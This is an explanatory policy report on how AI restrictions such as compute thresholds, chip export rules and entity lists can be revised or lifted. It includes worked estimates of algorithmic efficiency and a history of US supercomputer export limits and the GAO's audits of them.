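# Procedures for lifting AI restrictions once the underlying risk has changed

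## What an AI restriction is and how one can be lifted

An AI restriction is any binding limit or extra duty on an AI model, a chip, a company or a use. Governments impose most of them by law, and AI companies impose others on their own products. Each is based on a judgment of risk made when the restriction was written. That judgment can become outdated as methods improve or rivals catch up, or it can turn out to have been wrong. Whoever is responsible for the restriction may then have to loosen it, change the threshold at which it applies, or end it. Procedures for doing this are much older than AI, and the most heavily used ones come from sanctions and export control.

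Four kinds of AI restriction are in force at the end of 2026. Some laws attach extra duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers above its computing threshold to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Export rules limit who can buy the chips used to train such models. Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent company, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Governments also keep lists of companies that others may not freely supply. The US Commerce Department added the Singapore-based company Megaspeed to its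 Entity List in November 2026, so American companies need a licence to sell it technology, according to Bonifacic's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (2026). Some companies also limit their own releases. Anthropic offers one model under two names, Fable to everybody with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos only to organisations that apply for it, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

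### Thresholds and proxies

California's rule applies when training a model takes more than 10^26 FLOPs (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do 10^26 of them, and ten thousand such machines would need about four months. The total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning. A total above which a rule applies is called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act also has one, at 10^25 FLOPs.

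Lawmakers worry that an AI model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and training compute is an easily measured proxy for that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a "very imperfect proxy". More compute tends to give a model more capabilities, and more capabilities tend to make it more dangerous, but both relationships are loose. The paper concludes that a compute threshold should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

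A capability threshold is tied more closely to the risk than a compute threshold is. It is a level of tested ability, such as giving real help with a cyberattack, above which a rule applies. However, a model must be built before it can be tested, whereas a developer can estimate compute in advance. Senate Bill 53 uses both kinds of threshold. Compute determines which models the law covers, and the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must then set and publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When the state's Department of Technology advises on changing the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell beforehand that a definition covers them, and whether outsiders can check. Those are good reasons to keep a proxy, but a proxy can meet both criteria after it has stopped tracking the risk.

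### Five ways a risk can change

A training compute threshold can gradually stop tracking the risk it stands in for. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability gained per unit of training compute, rises as methods improve, so a model below the threshold today may match one that was above it a few years ago. This is a reason to lower the threshold, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats efficiency gains as setting only the upper limit on how fast it needs to fall, and as a possible argument for raising it. Lowering the threshold in step with efficiency keeps it tied to a fixed level of capability, which may become less dangerous over time.

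A restriction may stop reducing risk because the capability becomes available elsewhere. A limit on one seller then reduces that seller's business without keeping anything from the buyer. Export law calls an official finding that this has happened "foreign availability". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicts that the problem will grow, because limits on what models can do become harder to sustain as smaller and smaller groups learn to train advanced systems. Senate Bill 53 makes a narrow exception for information that is already available. A model's output does not count towards "catastrophic risk" if people can already get substantially the same information from a public source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose AI model. The exception therefore covers a recipe published in a textbook, but not one available only from a rival's freely downloadable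 model. This limit makes sense, since otherwise each dangerous model would excuse the next, but it also means the law does not account for what is probably the most common way for an AI capability to spread.

Society can adapt so that the same capability does less damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts the possible measures by the stage at which they act. If an AI system is good at breaking into computers, criminal penalties for using it that way are avoidance, because they discourage dangerous use of a capability that is already available. Patching software to stop the break-in is defence, and keeping backups that let a hospital recover its records afterwards is remedy. According to the paper, some adaptation is likely to happen by default, but enough is likely only with deliberate effort and considerable investment. If that is right, the passing of time is weak evidence that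 a restriction has served its purpose, and someone has to check whether measures such as hospital backups are in place.

New evidence can also show that people first overestimated or underestimated a risk. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms, is the best-known case of overestimation. In 1974, biologists unsure of the dangers held off from some experiments, and a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 set terms for resuming them. Containment was to match the estimated risk. *Exploring the Impact of Tensions in Stakeholder Norms* recounts that the scientists accepted that their estimates would be intuitive at first and would improve with knowledge. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. It then relaxed them in stages, as experiments and expert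 reviews pointed to less danger than feared. The revision of December 1978 adopted, with a few changes, the recommendations of a meeting of specialists at Ascot in England. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the revision also suggested that the burden of proof should shift to those who wanted special precautions. *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops* describes how, into the early 1980s, NIH exempted some types of experiment from review and left more decisions to others. However, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes the NIH and EMBO, a European organisation of molecular biologists, as coordinating their efforts to relax the American rules, so some of the people weighing the evidence belonged to the field that the rules were slowing down.

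Finally, the restricted party can change its conduct. This matters most for lists of restricted companies, where the danger comes from what a company does with a product or who owns it. A firm that passed chips on to a forbidden buyer can stop, or sell the business responsible. The evidence for such changes is mostly in the firm's own files, so it is easy for the firm to produce and hard for anyone else to check. By contrast, a restricted company may know no more than an outside researcher about how far a capability has spread or how well society can defend against it.

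Several of these changes can happen together and support opposite decisions about a restriction. Better training methods allow stronger models to be trained below a compute threshold, which is a reason to tighten it. But they also put those models within reach of people the threshold was never going to stop, which weakens the case for keeping it.

### The procedures

Four procedures recur across sanctions, export control and AI law. They differ most in what happens when everyone involved does nothing.

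| Procedure | How it works | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Delisting petition | A restricted party formally asks the authority to take it off a list | The restriction stays |
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date unless someone renews it | The restriction ends |
| Periodic revision | An authority must re-examine the rule or threshold at set intervals | The restriction stays as it was |
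| Automatic trigger | The rule changes when a stated fact occurs, such as a rival product going on sale | The rule changes once the fact occurs, though an official may first have to certify it |

Actual rules don't always fit the table neatly. For instance, an expiry date can apply to the suspension of a restriction instead of the restriction itself. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls within the Commerce Department, expanded its company lists to cover the listed companies' affiliates. It suspended that rule in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027. If BIS does nothing before then, the restriction comes back.

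A duty to review a restriction also does not oblige anyone to change it. California's Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the definitions in Senate Bill 53 need updating, but the legislature is free to ignore the report. *Training Compute Thresholds* describes two ways to update numerical limits. The law can set a value and task a regulator with updating it (periodic revision), or it can include a formula that changes the value automatically (an automatic trigger). A formula updates the value even if officials do nothing, but its drafters have to predict correctly, years ahead, what will matter.

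An authority can also repeal its own restriction. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that it had issued that January. Morrison Foerster's note mentions protests from industry and allied governments as background, but no finding that the risk had fallen. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

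### Questions for every case

The name of a procedure says little about how hard it is to use. Five questions bring that out.

- Who may start a change? For the Entity List the answer, in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, is the listed company itself or any government department on the committee that runs the list. The regulation gives the company's customers no such right.
- Who bears the burden of proof, and what must they prove? The NIH revision of 1978 shows how much can turn on this. An experiment about which nobody knew much either way would need special precautions under one allocation and none under the other.
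- Who decides, and by what majority? The Entity List committee adds a company by majority vote and removes one only by unanimous vote, so the same evidence can be enough to list a company and not enough to free it. There may also be more than one authority to satisfy. *Asilomar Goes Underground* tells how the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, took up its own recombinant DNA rules just as the NIH issued national ones.
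- How long does it take? The Entity List committee must vote within 30 days of receiving a proposal unless its members all agree to wait. The AI Diffusion Rule spent eighteen months in between, unenforced and still on the books, and Morrison Foerster reports that companies could not be sure which parts of it still held.
- What is the default, the result if nobody takes a decision?

A harder question is whether a restriction changed because the risk did or for another reason, such as trade talks or lobbying. The AI Diffusion Rule shows that a restriction can end without anyone establishing that the danger has passed. A restriction can also outlast the danger because no one with the power to end it has a reason to act.

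### Lifting too early and lifting too late

Under any of these procedures, an authority will sometimes lift a restriction too early, exposing people to a danger that is still there, or too late, blocking useful work after the danger has passed.

Different people are harmed in each case. At an earlier and smaller Asilomar meeting, in 1973, the Yale scientist Francis Black complained that safety precautions would mean fewer research grants and slower progress against cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes a speech in which Black argued that scientists who believed in that mission ought "to accept some risk", even if five or ten people died. His calculation may well have been right. But laboratory workers and perhaps their neighbours would have been put at risk to save future cancer patients, whom nobody could name.

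AI restrictions divide the burdens in much the same way. When Anthropic released an earlier version of its restricted model to the public in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and says they intervene in under 5 per cent of sessions. That caution burdens users with harmless questions, whereas safeguards that were too loose would have harmed the owners of any computers that somebody used the model to attack.

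This gives both sides a reason to misjudge the risk. An official who lifts a restriction on a company that then does harm can expect an inquiry, while keeping a harmless company on a list for three extra years rarely makes the news. The company is hurt by every month of delay and would bear little of any harm it caused to others.

The usual argument for caution is that lifting a restriction too early is harder to undo than lifting it too late. A developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but a government that refuses a licence this year can grant it next year. This argument is strong for models and chips, but weaker than it first appears, because delay can also do permanent harm. Customers who turn to another supplier may not come back, and a treatment that arrives two years late cannot help patients who died in that time.

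The choice of procedure largely determines whether a restriction ends too early or too late, usually without anyone saying so. If removing a company from a list requires a unanimous vote, the company will tend to stay on it too long. A rule that lapses unless the legislature renews it will end too early whenever the legislature is busy with something else.

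## How a fixed compute threshold loses track of risk

The European Union settled on its threshold of 10^25 FLOPs in 2023 and has not changed it. Since then, developers have learned to train much more capable models with 10^25 FLOPs, and the leading companies have begun training with many times that amount. The first change is a reason to lower the threshold. The arithmetic makes it a stronger argument than the second change, which people usually cite as a reason to raise the threshold.

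### Two drifts

Start with a capability that worried lawmakers in 2023, and call the computation needed to train a model with that capability C0. If better methods make training g times more efficient every year, then after t years the same capability needs

C(t) = C0 / g^t

Call the size of the largest training runs in 2023 F0. If they grow by a factor of h every year, then after t years they reach

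F(t) = F0 × h^t

Suppose that C0 and F0 are both 10^25 FLOPs, roughly in line with the 2.1×10^25 that Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates OpenAI's GPT-4 took. Let g be 3, the most widely quoted estimate, and h be 4.5. After three years, g^t is 27, so a developer can reach the 2023 capability with about 3.7×10^23 FLOPs, or 4 per cent of the computation that triggers the rule. Meanwhile, h^t is about 91, so the largest runs have reached roughly 9×10^26 FLOPs, and a run of 10^25 has moved from the front of the field to somewhere in the middle.

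A regulator who wants the threshold to keep tracking the 2023 level of capability should lower it to 3.7×10^23, while one who wants it to pick out the most advanced models should raise it to 9×10^26. After three years, the second figure is about 2,500 times the first, and that ratio grows by a factor of 13.5 every year. Whether the existing threshold is too high or too low depends on which purpose the regulator chooses.

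A model trained with 10^25 FLOPs may be ordinary in 2026, but with a 27-fold gain in training efficiency since 2023, it is roughly as capable as a 2023 model trained with 2.7×10^26 FLOPs. If models at the threshold were dangerous in 2023, each model above it today is probably more dangerous, however many there are. As training runs grow, more models cross the threshold, which makes supervision more expensive but doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Raising the threshold on grounds of risk requires evidence that the original fear was exaggerated or that society now copes better with the danger.

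### How fast efficiency improves

Almost everything in the first formula depends on g, and estimates of g are poor. Anson Ho surveyed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found error bars running from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's own best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50, and Ho adds that the guess might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". At the higher end, Aaron Scher, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), expects about 20 for the coming year, with a range of 2 to 200. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.)

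The table applies these rates to a capability that needed 10^25 FLOPs in 2023. Its last column uses the figure from *Training Compute Thresholds* of about 1.9×10^20 FLOPs per week for one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI training, running at full speed. Real training runs don't reach full speed, so they would need more chips than the table shows.

| Efficiency gain per year (g) | Whose figure | FLOPs needed after three years | A100 chips to do it in a week |
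|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Ho's range | 1.25×10^24 | 6,600 |
| 3 | The most quoted estimate | 3.7×10^23 | 2,000 |
| 10 | Ho's best guess | 10^22 | 53 |
| 20 | Scher's expectation | 1.25×10^21 | 7 |
| 50 | High end of Ho's range | 8×10^19 | 1, in about three days |

The rate in the last row probably can't hold for three years, because it would let anyone with a single chip train a model as good as GPT-4 over a long weekend. But the direction of the drift is not in serious doubt, since even a twofold gain each year would cut the compute needed for the capability to an eighth of the threshold after three years.

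Researchers estimate g in two main ways. In the first, they choose a score on some set of tests, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and draw a line through those models by release date. The slope of the line is g. The line often rests on only a few models, so one unusual pair can badly distort the estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models alone would imply a gain of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

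The second way is to fit a statistical model relating compute, capability and time. This uses more of the data, but the result depends on the researchers' assumptions. Ho concedes having assumed in one paper that all companies were equally skilled at any given date, which they plainly are not. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, calculated that this assumption could have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

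The estimates also measure different things. The familiar figure of 3 comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Its data end in 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two more sources with similar figures, including a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and included gains from later stages of training. The compute needed to reach the typical capability level in the data fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average across levels gave a factor of about 60.

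Scher measured what the post calls catch-up, which is how soon others can reach a capability with less compute after someone first reaches it. Latecomers can get there partly by copying a stronger model's outputs and partly because they know the capability is possible. Catch-up is the right rate to use for a legal threshold because the worry is that a developer below the threshold will match a model above it. A regulator who plans around 3 is probably using too low a number.

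Scher's figures may still be too high. In the comments on the full version of Scher's post, one critic objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and that some of them need less compute for training because they use more each time someone runs them. But when asked for a forecast, the same critic predicted that the compute needed to match one strong 2025 model would fall about 13-fold in a year. The difference between that and Ho's 10 is small for this literature.

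Another problem is that the formula assumes g is the same for small and large training runs. Ho describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOPs and 26 times more efficient at 3×10^16. If gains shrink as runs get smaller, the compute needed for the 2023 capability falls more slowly the lower it gets, and the bottom rows of the table are too pessimistic. This correction is plausible, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOPs and the researchers extrapolated the trend to 10^23, so nobody has yet tested it at the sizes that matter.

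Governments could try to slow the drift by restricting the compute available for research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 algorithmic improvements used in two leading open models. About half would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. The count covers only published experiments and leaves out failures. Still, a cap would have to be extremely tight to slow the drift much.

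### How many models are above the thresholds

Growth in training compute is easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent interval of 4 to 6. At the rates in that interval, the largest runs would grow by a factor of 64 to 216 over three years, compared with 91 in the worked example.

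The average may hide a recent slowdown. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still Grok 4, from mid-2025, at about 5×10^26 FLOPs. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took 4.6×10^26. Companies may have trained bigger models without disclosing the totals, but Ho also says that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute.

In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* identified one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported more than 10^25 FLOPs, and said there might be a handful of others. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above that level and another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. Three models on the list are above 10^26, the threshold in California's law: Grok 3, Grok 4 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26.

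These counts are uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a company discloses too little, the institute often infers training compute from test scores, and in its checks these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that actually took 7.9×10^24 FLOPs to train, the method gave 1.5×10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's threshold. The method also becomes less accurate as training efficiency improves, because newer models reach the same scores with less compute. A regulator can get better figures because it can require developers to report their totals.

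Forecasters expected the number of models above these thresholds to climb steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used Epoch AI's data to model how each year's releases would spread across different amounts of compute, and forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. For 10^26, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The public list ends too early to test these projections. However, they assume that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and if Grok 4 is still the largest, that growth has stalled for now.

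A lower threshold shows how many more models pass a fixed threshold over a longer period. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^23 FLOPs for models trained mainly on biological data. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, 11 models of any kind had passed 10^23 FLOPs in 2020 and 81 by 2024. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324. Better record-keeping explains some of that rise, but hardly most of it.

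### What training compute leaves out

Both formulas treat training compute as what makes a model capable. This was always a simplification, and it has become less accurate as developers have found other ways to improve models.

A model can make up for less training by using more computation when it is run, for example by writing out a long chain of reasoning before answering or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOPs of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that computes more during use. These numbers are illustrative, but whatever the true ratio, none of the thresholds the paper examined imposes any duty based on computation after training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that this risk is partly limited, because if dangerous results take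 an enormous amount of reasoning, only someone with a large cluster of chips can get them.

A compute threshold can also miss improvements made after the main training run, when developers adjust a model with examples and human feedback. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that this further training usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run, yet could improve a model as much as multiplying the main run's compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs could perform like one trained with 2×10^25. The EU counts further training towards its total, but this changes the total little if the extra compute is so small, which is one reason Heim and Koessler would have left it out. Developers have since put much more effort into this stage, particularly to teach models to reason, and there is too little public data to tell how much compute it now takes.

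Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, may be the most serious gap in a compute threshold. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the compute. Analysts typically count only the compute spent on the small model and leave out the teacher's training. But a distilled model can't do more than its teacher, so a threshold can still identify the first model to reach a dangerous capability, even if it then fails to identify the copies.

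Copies of the leading models, or at least equivalents, arrive quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best freely downloadable model trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. Not all of that catching up comes from distillation, and the figures don't separate the causes.

### The argument for raising it

Society's adaptation to a capability works against efficiency, and the same arithmetic can express it. Let a be the factor by which adaptation raises, each year, the level of capability that society can live with, measured as the extra compute it would once have taken to reach that level. The threshold that keeps risk constant is then

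T(t) = C0 × (a / g)^t

If g is 3, adaptation, a, must also be 3 a year to keep the threshold constant. With no adaptation, a is 1 and the threshold should fall 27-fold in three years. If a is 6, the threshold should rise eightfold over the same period.

Nobody has measured *a*, and one number probably could not describe it. A software company can patch a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a country may need years to prepare for an engineered disease. The evidence is also thin. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos asked US adults about cyber incidents in June and September 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and found no detectable increase in the share affected. Good defences could explain this result, but so could attackers being slow to use the new tools. A household survey would also provide little evidence about a rare attack on a power grid, so the result does not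 support raising a threshold.

Researchers can estimate a range for g, but a is a matter of judgment. Any rule that adjusts the threshold using only measurable quantities will therefore tend to lower it, whether or not the risk has grown.

Heim and Koessler give two further reasons for raising a threshold. One is learning that models above it are harmless. The other is that, as chips get cheaper, the rule reaches smaller companies that are less able to bear its burdens. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so the hardware for a given number of FLOPs now costs about 30 per cent of what it did three years ago. That is a fair reason to spare small firms, but it doesn't show that their models are safe.

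### Is compute still the best first filter?

Heim and Koessler accept nearly all of these defects and still defend using a compute threshold. Their main argument is that compute can be estimated before a model is trained, while capability tests have to wait for the finished model. Outsiders such as cloud providers can also check the compute figure without seeing a company's secrets. The threshold is hard to evade, they argue, because for a given training method, using less compute produces a weaker model. They would use the threshold only to decide which companies must notify the government and test their models. The test results would determine which safeguards a company needs, and a company that had added security as a precaution could drop it if its model proved harmless.

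The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further in a 2024 critique. As Ansari summarises it, the relationship between training compute and risk is not stable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the threshold's purpose, since a first filter need not measure risk accurately. This is persuasive for models that the filter catches by mistake, because testing will clear them. But it does not address risky models below the threshold, which nobody is obliged to test and whose number grows every year as efficiency improves.

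Dean Ball's 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that governments run into trouble whether they raise a compute threshold or leave it alone. If they keep raising it to follow the largest runs, they regulate a few big companies that already test their models, while smaller firms soon reach the same capabilities without supervision. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. Ball adds that compute is a cost, which companies try to cut. Banking rules based on a bank's size, by contrast, use a measure that banks want to increase.

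Ball's point about incentives fits companies that are following the leaders better than it fits the leaders themselves, who have put their savings into bigger training runs, which is why h is above 1. The practical disagreement is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. Ball would still let governments require reports from the developers of the very largest models. The disagreement is over whether crossing a threshold should also oblige a company to test its model and manage the risks, or whether that should be left to voluntary standards and existing law.

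Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues moved somewhat closer to the critics' view in a 2025 study for the European Commission, also called *Training Compute Thresholds*. They found that the link between the main training run and capability had weakened, and said their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. They still call compute the best available proxy before release, but advise using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of tracking a fixed level of capability. A threshold of 10^25 is already too low for that purpose, since Epoch AI's list had 33 models above it by mid-2025, though several of those are now old.

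Heim and Koessler's advice in effect accepts the first half of Ball's dilemma. The threshold follows the frontier and no longer covers last year's dangerous capability, which is by then available to smaller firms. That is tolerable if society has adapted in the meantime. If adaptation does not keep pace, they think a threshold below the frontier could be warranted.

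## Supercomputer exports: a threshold the United States kept raising

The United States has already tried raising a computing threshold as computers got faster, in its controls on supercomputer exports. Companies needed a licence to sell a machine above a set speed to countries such as China and Russia, because computers that forecast the weather could also help to design submarines and nuclear warheads. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) raised the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer from 195 million operations a second to 1.5 billion. By 2002 the limit for China and Russia was 190 billion. Congress had meanwhile told the President to justify each increase, and its auditors checked the justifications, so there is an unusually detailed record of how officials chose the numbers.

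### MTOPS and the country tiers

The threshold was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. This is a measure of a machine's speed, whereas an AI compute threshold is a total number of operations. Under the 1994 rule, an exporter worked out how quickly each processor could add or multiply, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers it handled, and then combined the figures for all the processors in the machine. The result was a theoretical speed, and real programs might run much more slowly.

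In 1998 an ordinary personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip rated about 408 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. That rating was twice the speed that had defined a supercomputer at the start of 1994.

From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. Officials sorted countries into four tiers using six criteria, including weapons programmes, membership of international control agreements and relations with the United States. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe, Japan and other close allies, could buy any computer without a licence. Tier 2, which included Latin America, South Korea and much of South-East Asia, could buy machines of up to 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3, the subject of most of the later arguments, had 50 countries, among them China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Its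 limits were 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and 7,000 for civilian ones. Tier 4, made up of Iran, Iraq, North Korea and four others, could buy almost nothing.

### The increases

The table lists the seven changes the government made while it used MTOPS and the main changes since. From 1996 the figures are the limits for tier 3. From 2006 they are in weighted teraflops (WT), the unit of a newer formula. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which appears in the later rows, is a group of about forty states that coordinate their export controls by consensus.

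| Date | New limit | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS (from 195) | Agreement with Japan, the US partner in a two-country supercomputer regime |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | A study that judged such machines too widespread to control |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Computers with four and eight Pentium processors, due in July 2000 |
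| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Mass-market processors due within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | A 26,000 MTOPS machine due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Better technology, mass-market sales and foreign supply |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, due in early 2002 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | New formula, and the power of clusters already running in China |
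| June 2011 | 1.5 WT | Wassenaar agreement of December 2009 |
| July 2012 | 3 WT | Wassenaar agreement of December 2011 |
| September 2016 | 12.5 WT | Wassenaar agreement of December 2015 |
| September 2017 | 16 WT | Wassenaar agreement of December 2016 |

The limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for three and a half years, then rose 27-fold in thirty months. The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold over those thirty months.

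The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in 1997, while recorded exports of such machines rose from 301 to 3,330. GAO cautioned that the new limits might not explain all of the change. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) lists 32 approvals and one refusal for fiscal 2001.

### The duty to justify an increase

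After the 1996 change, seventeen computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. Congress worried that American machines were helping foreign weapons programmes. In response, the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify Commerce before selling a machine of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 buyer. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence.

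The Act also set conditions for raising the limits. The President had to send Congress a report that did at least three things:

- address how far foreign countries could already supply computers between the old limit and the new one;
- address all the militarily significant uses of such computers;
- assess what those uses would mean for US national security.

At first, a new notification level took effect 180 days after the report. Congress had cut this wait to 60 days by January 2001, but the wait for moving a country out of tier 3 stayed at 120 days.

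The wait did little to slow the increases, because the President could raise the licence limit for civilian buyers at once. It did produce some odd results, such as a notification level that lasted only twenty days. The level rose to 28,000 MTOPS on 28 February 2001 after a six-month wait, then to 85,000 on 20 March, an increase President Clinton had reported before the 28,000 level took effect.

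Under the Act, a limit stays the same unless the President acts. Once the President has sent a report, the increase takes effect unless Congress stops it, and Congress stopped none of the increases in the table.

### The auditors' objections

GAO's 1998 report examined the 1996 change, which predated the Act. The administration had relied chiefly on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart that Commerce and Defense had commissioned. *Building on the Basics* concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be by 1997. The three researchers considered six factors, including a machine's size, its price, the number sold and how easily it could be upgraded, and they assumed that the government would lose track of a model after about two years of open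 sale.

GAO found no data behind these judgments. The study put the point at which tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units, and it did not estimate what better tracking would cost. It was also supposed to assess what countries of concern could do with the machines, but could not because the government did not collect the information systematically. The Defense Department did no threat assessment of its own because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it for one. Officials also could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 when the study they relied on had called anything below 4,000 uncontrollable. Commerce replied that the old policy was "a relic of the Cold War" and that computers were not a choke point for weapons production. Defense said it had considered the risks but gave GAO no new documents to show it.

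The July 1999 increase was the first under the Act. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) concluded that the President's report had covered foreign supply and military uses but not the effect on national security, and that the administration had instead described the economic importance of a strong computer industry. GAO also complained that nobody had defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the two terms on which the case for the increase depended.

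The limit of 12,300 MTOPS was based on the expected speed of a computer with eight Pentium processors, 12,251 MTOPS. GAO doubted that such a computer would be beyond control, because an industry forecast put sales in 2000 below 200,000 and buyers had to go back to the manufacturer before they could add Pentium III processors. Commerce answered that deciding what was beyond control required judgment. Both departments argued that the most serious security question was the armed forces' dependence on American computer makers staying ahead. GAO pointed out that tier 3 countries had received only 6 per cent of US exports of these machines.

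GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) covered that year's two increases. A 1998 study sponsored by Defense and Commerce listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The President's August report mentioned 22. The Defense officials responsible said they lacked the resources to do their own review and had drawn on three of the study's ten categories. GAO recommended that Commerce convene a panel of experts to look for a better system. Commerce and Defense said they were already studying the matter but gave GAO no evidence when asked.

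The justification for the January 2002 increase was probably the weakest. Industry representatives had told officials that servers with 32 Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers early that year, and the President's report named ten companies as makers. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO contacted all ten and found that only Unisys was producing one by May. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to. An industry coalition had requested the higher limit, and Unisys's head of government affairs was one of its co-chairs.

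Commerce could have tested the forecast with a formal assessment of foreign availability. Officials first said they had not done one because industry had made its case informally, and later said the department could not afford it. The old limit was costing American companies little business. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved all but one. Commerce denied that the coalition's letter was the only reason for the review, noting that most Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers altogether.

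The agency had been renamed the Government Accountability Office by 2006, when its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* found much the same gaps. Officials had compared data from government, industry and intelligence sources but kept no record of how this led them to choose 0.75 WT over other figures. Defense said that a full analysis of military uses was "impractical" because there were so many and computing changed so fast. It had instead looked at the 94 high-performance systems the US government was using for military and nuclear research in 2004. That seems a reasonable substitute, and Defense was probably right that nobody could compile a complete list. But the administration had neither told Congress this nor asked it to change the law.

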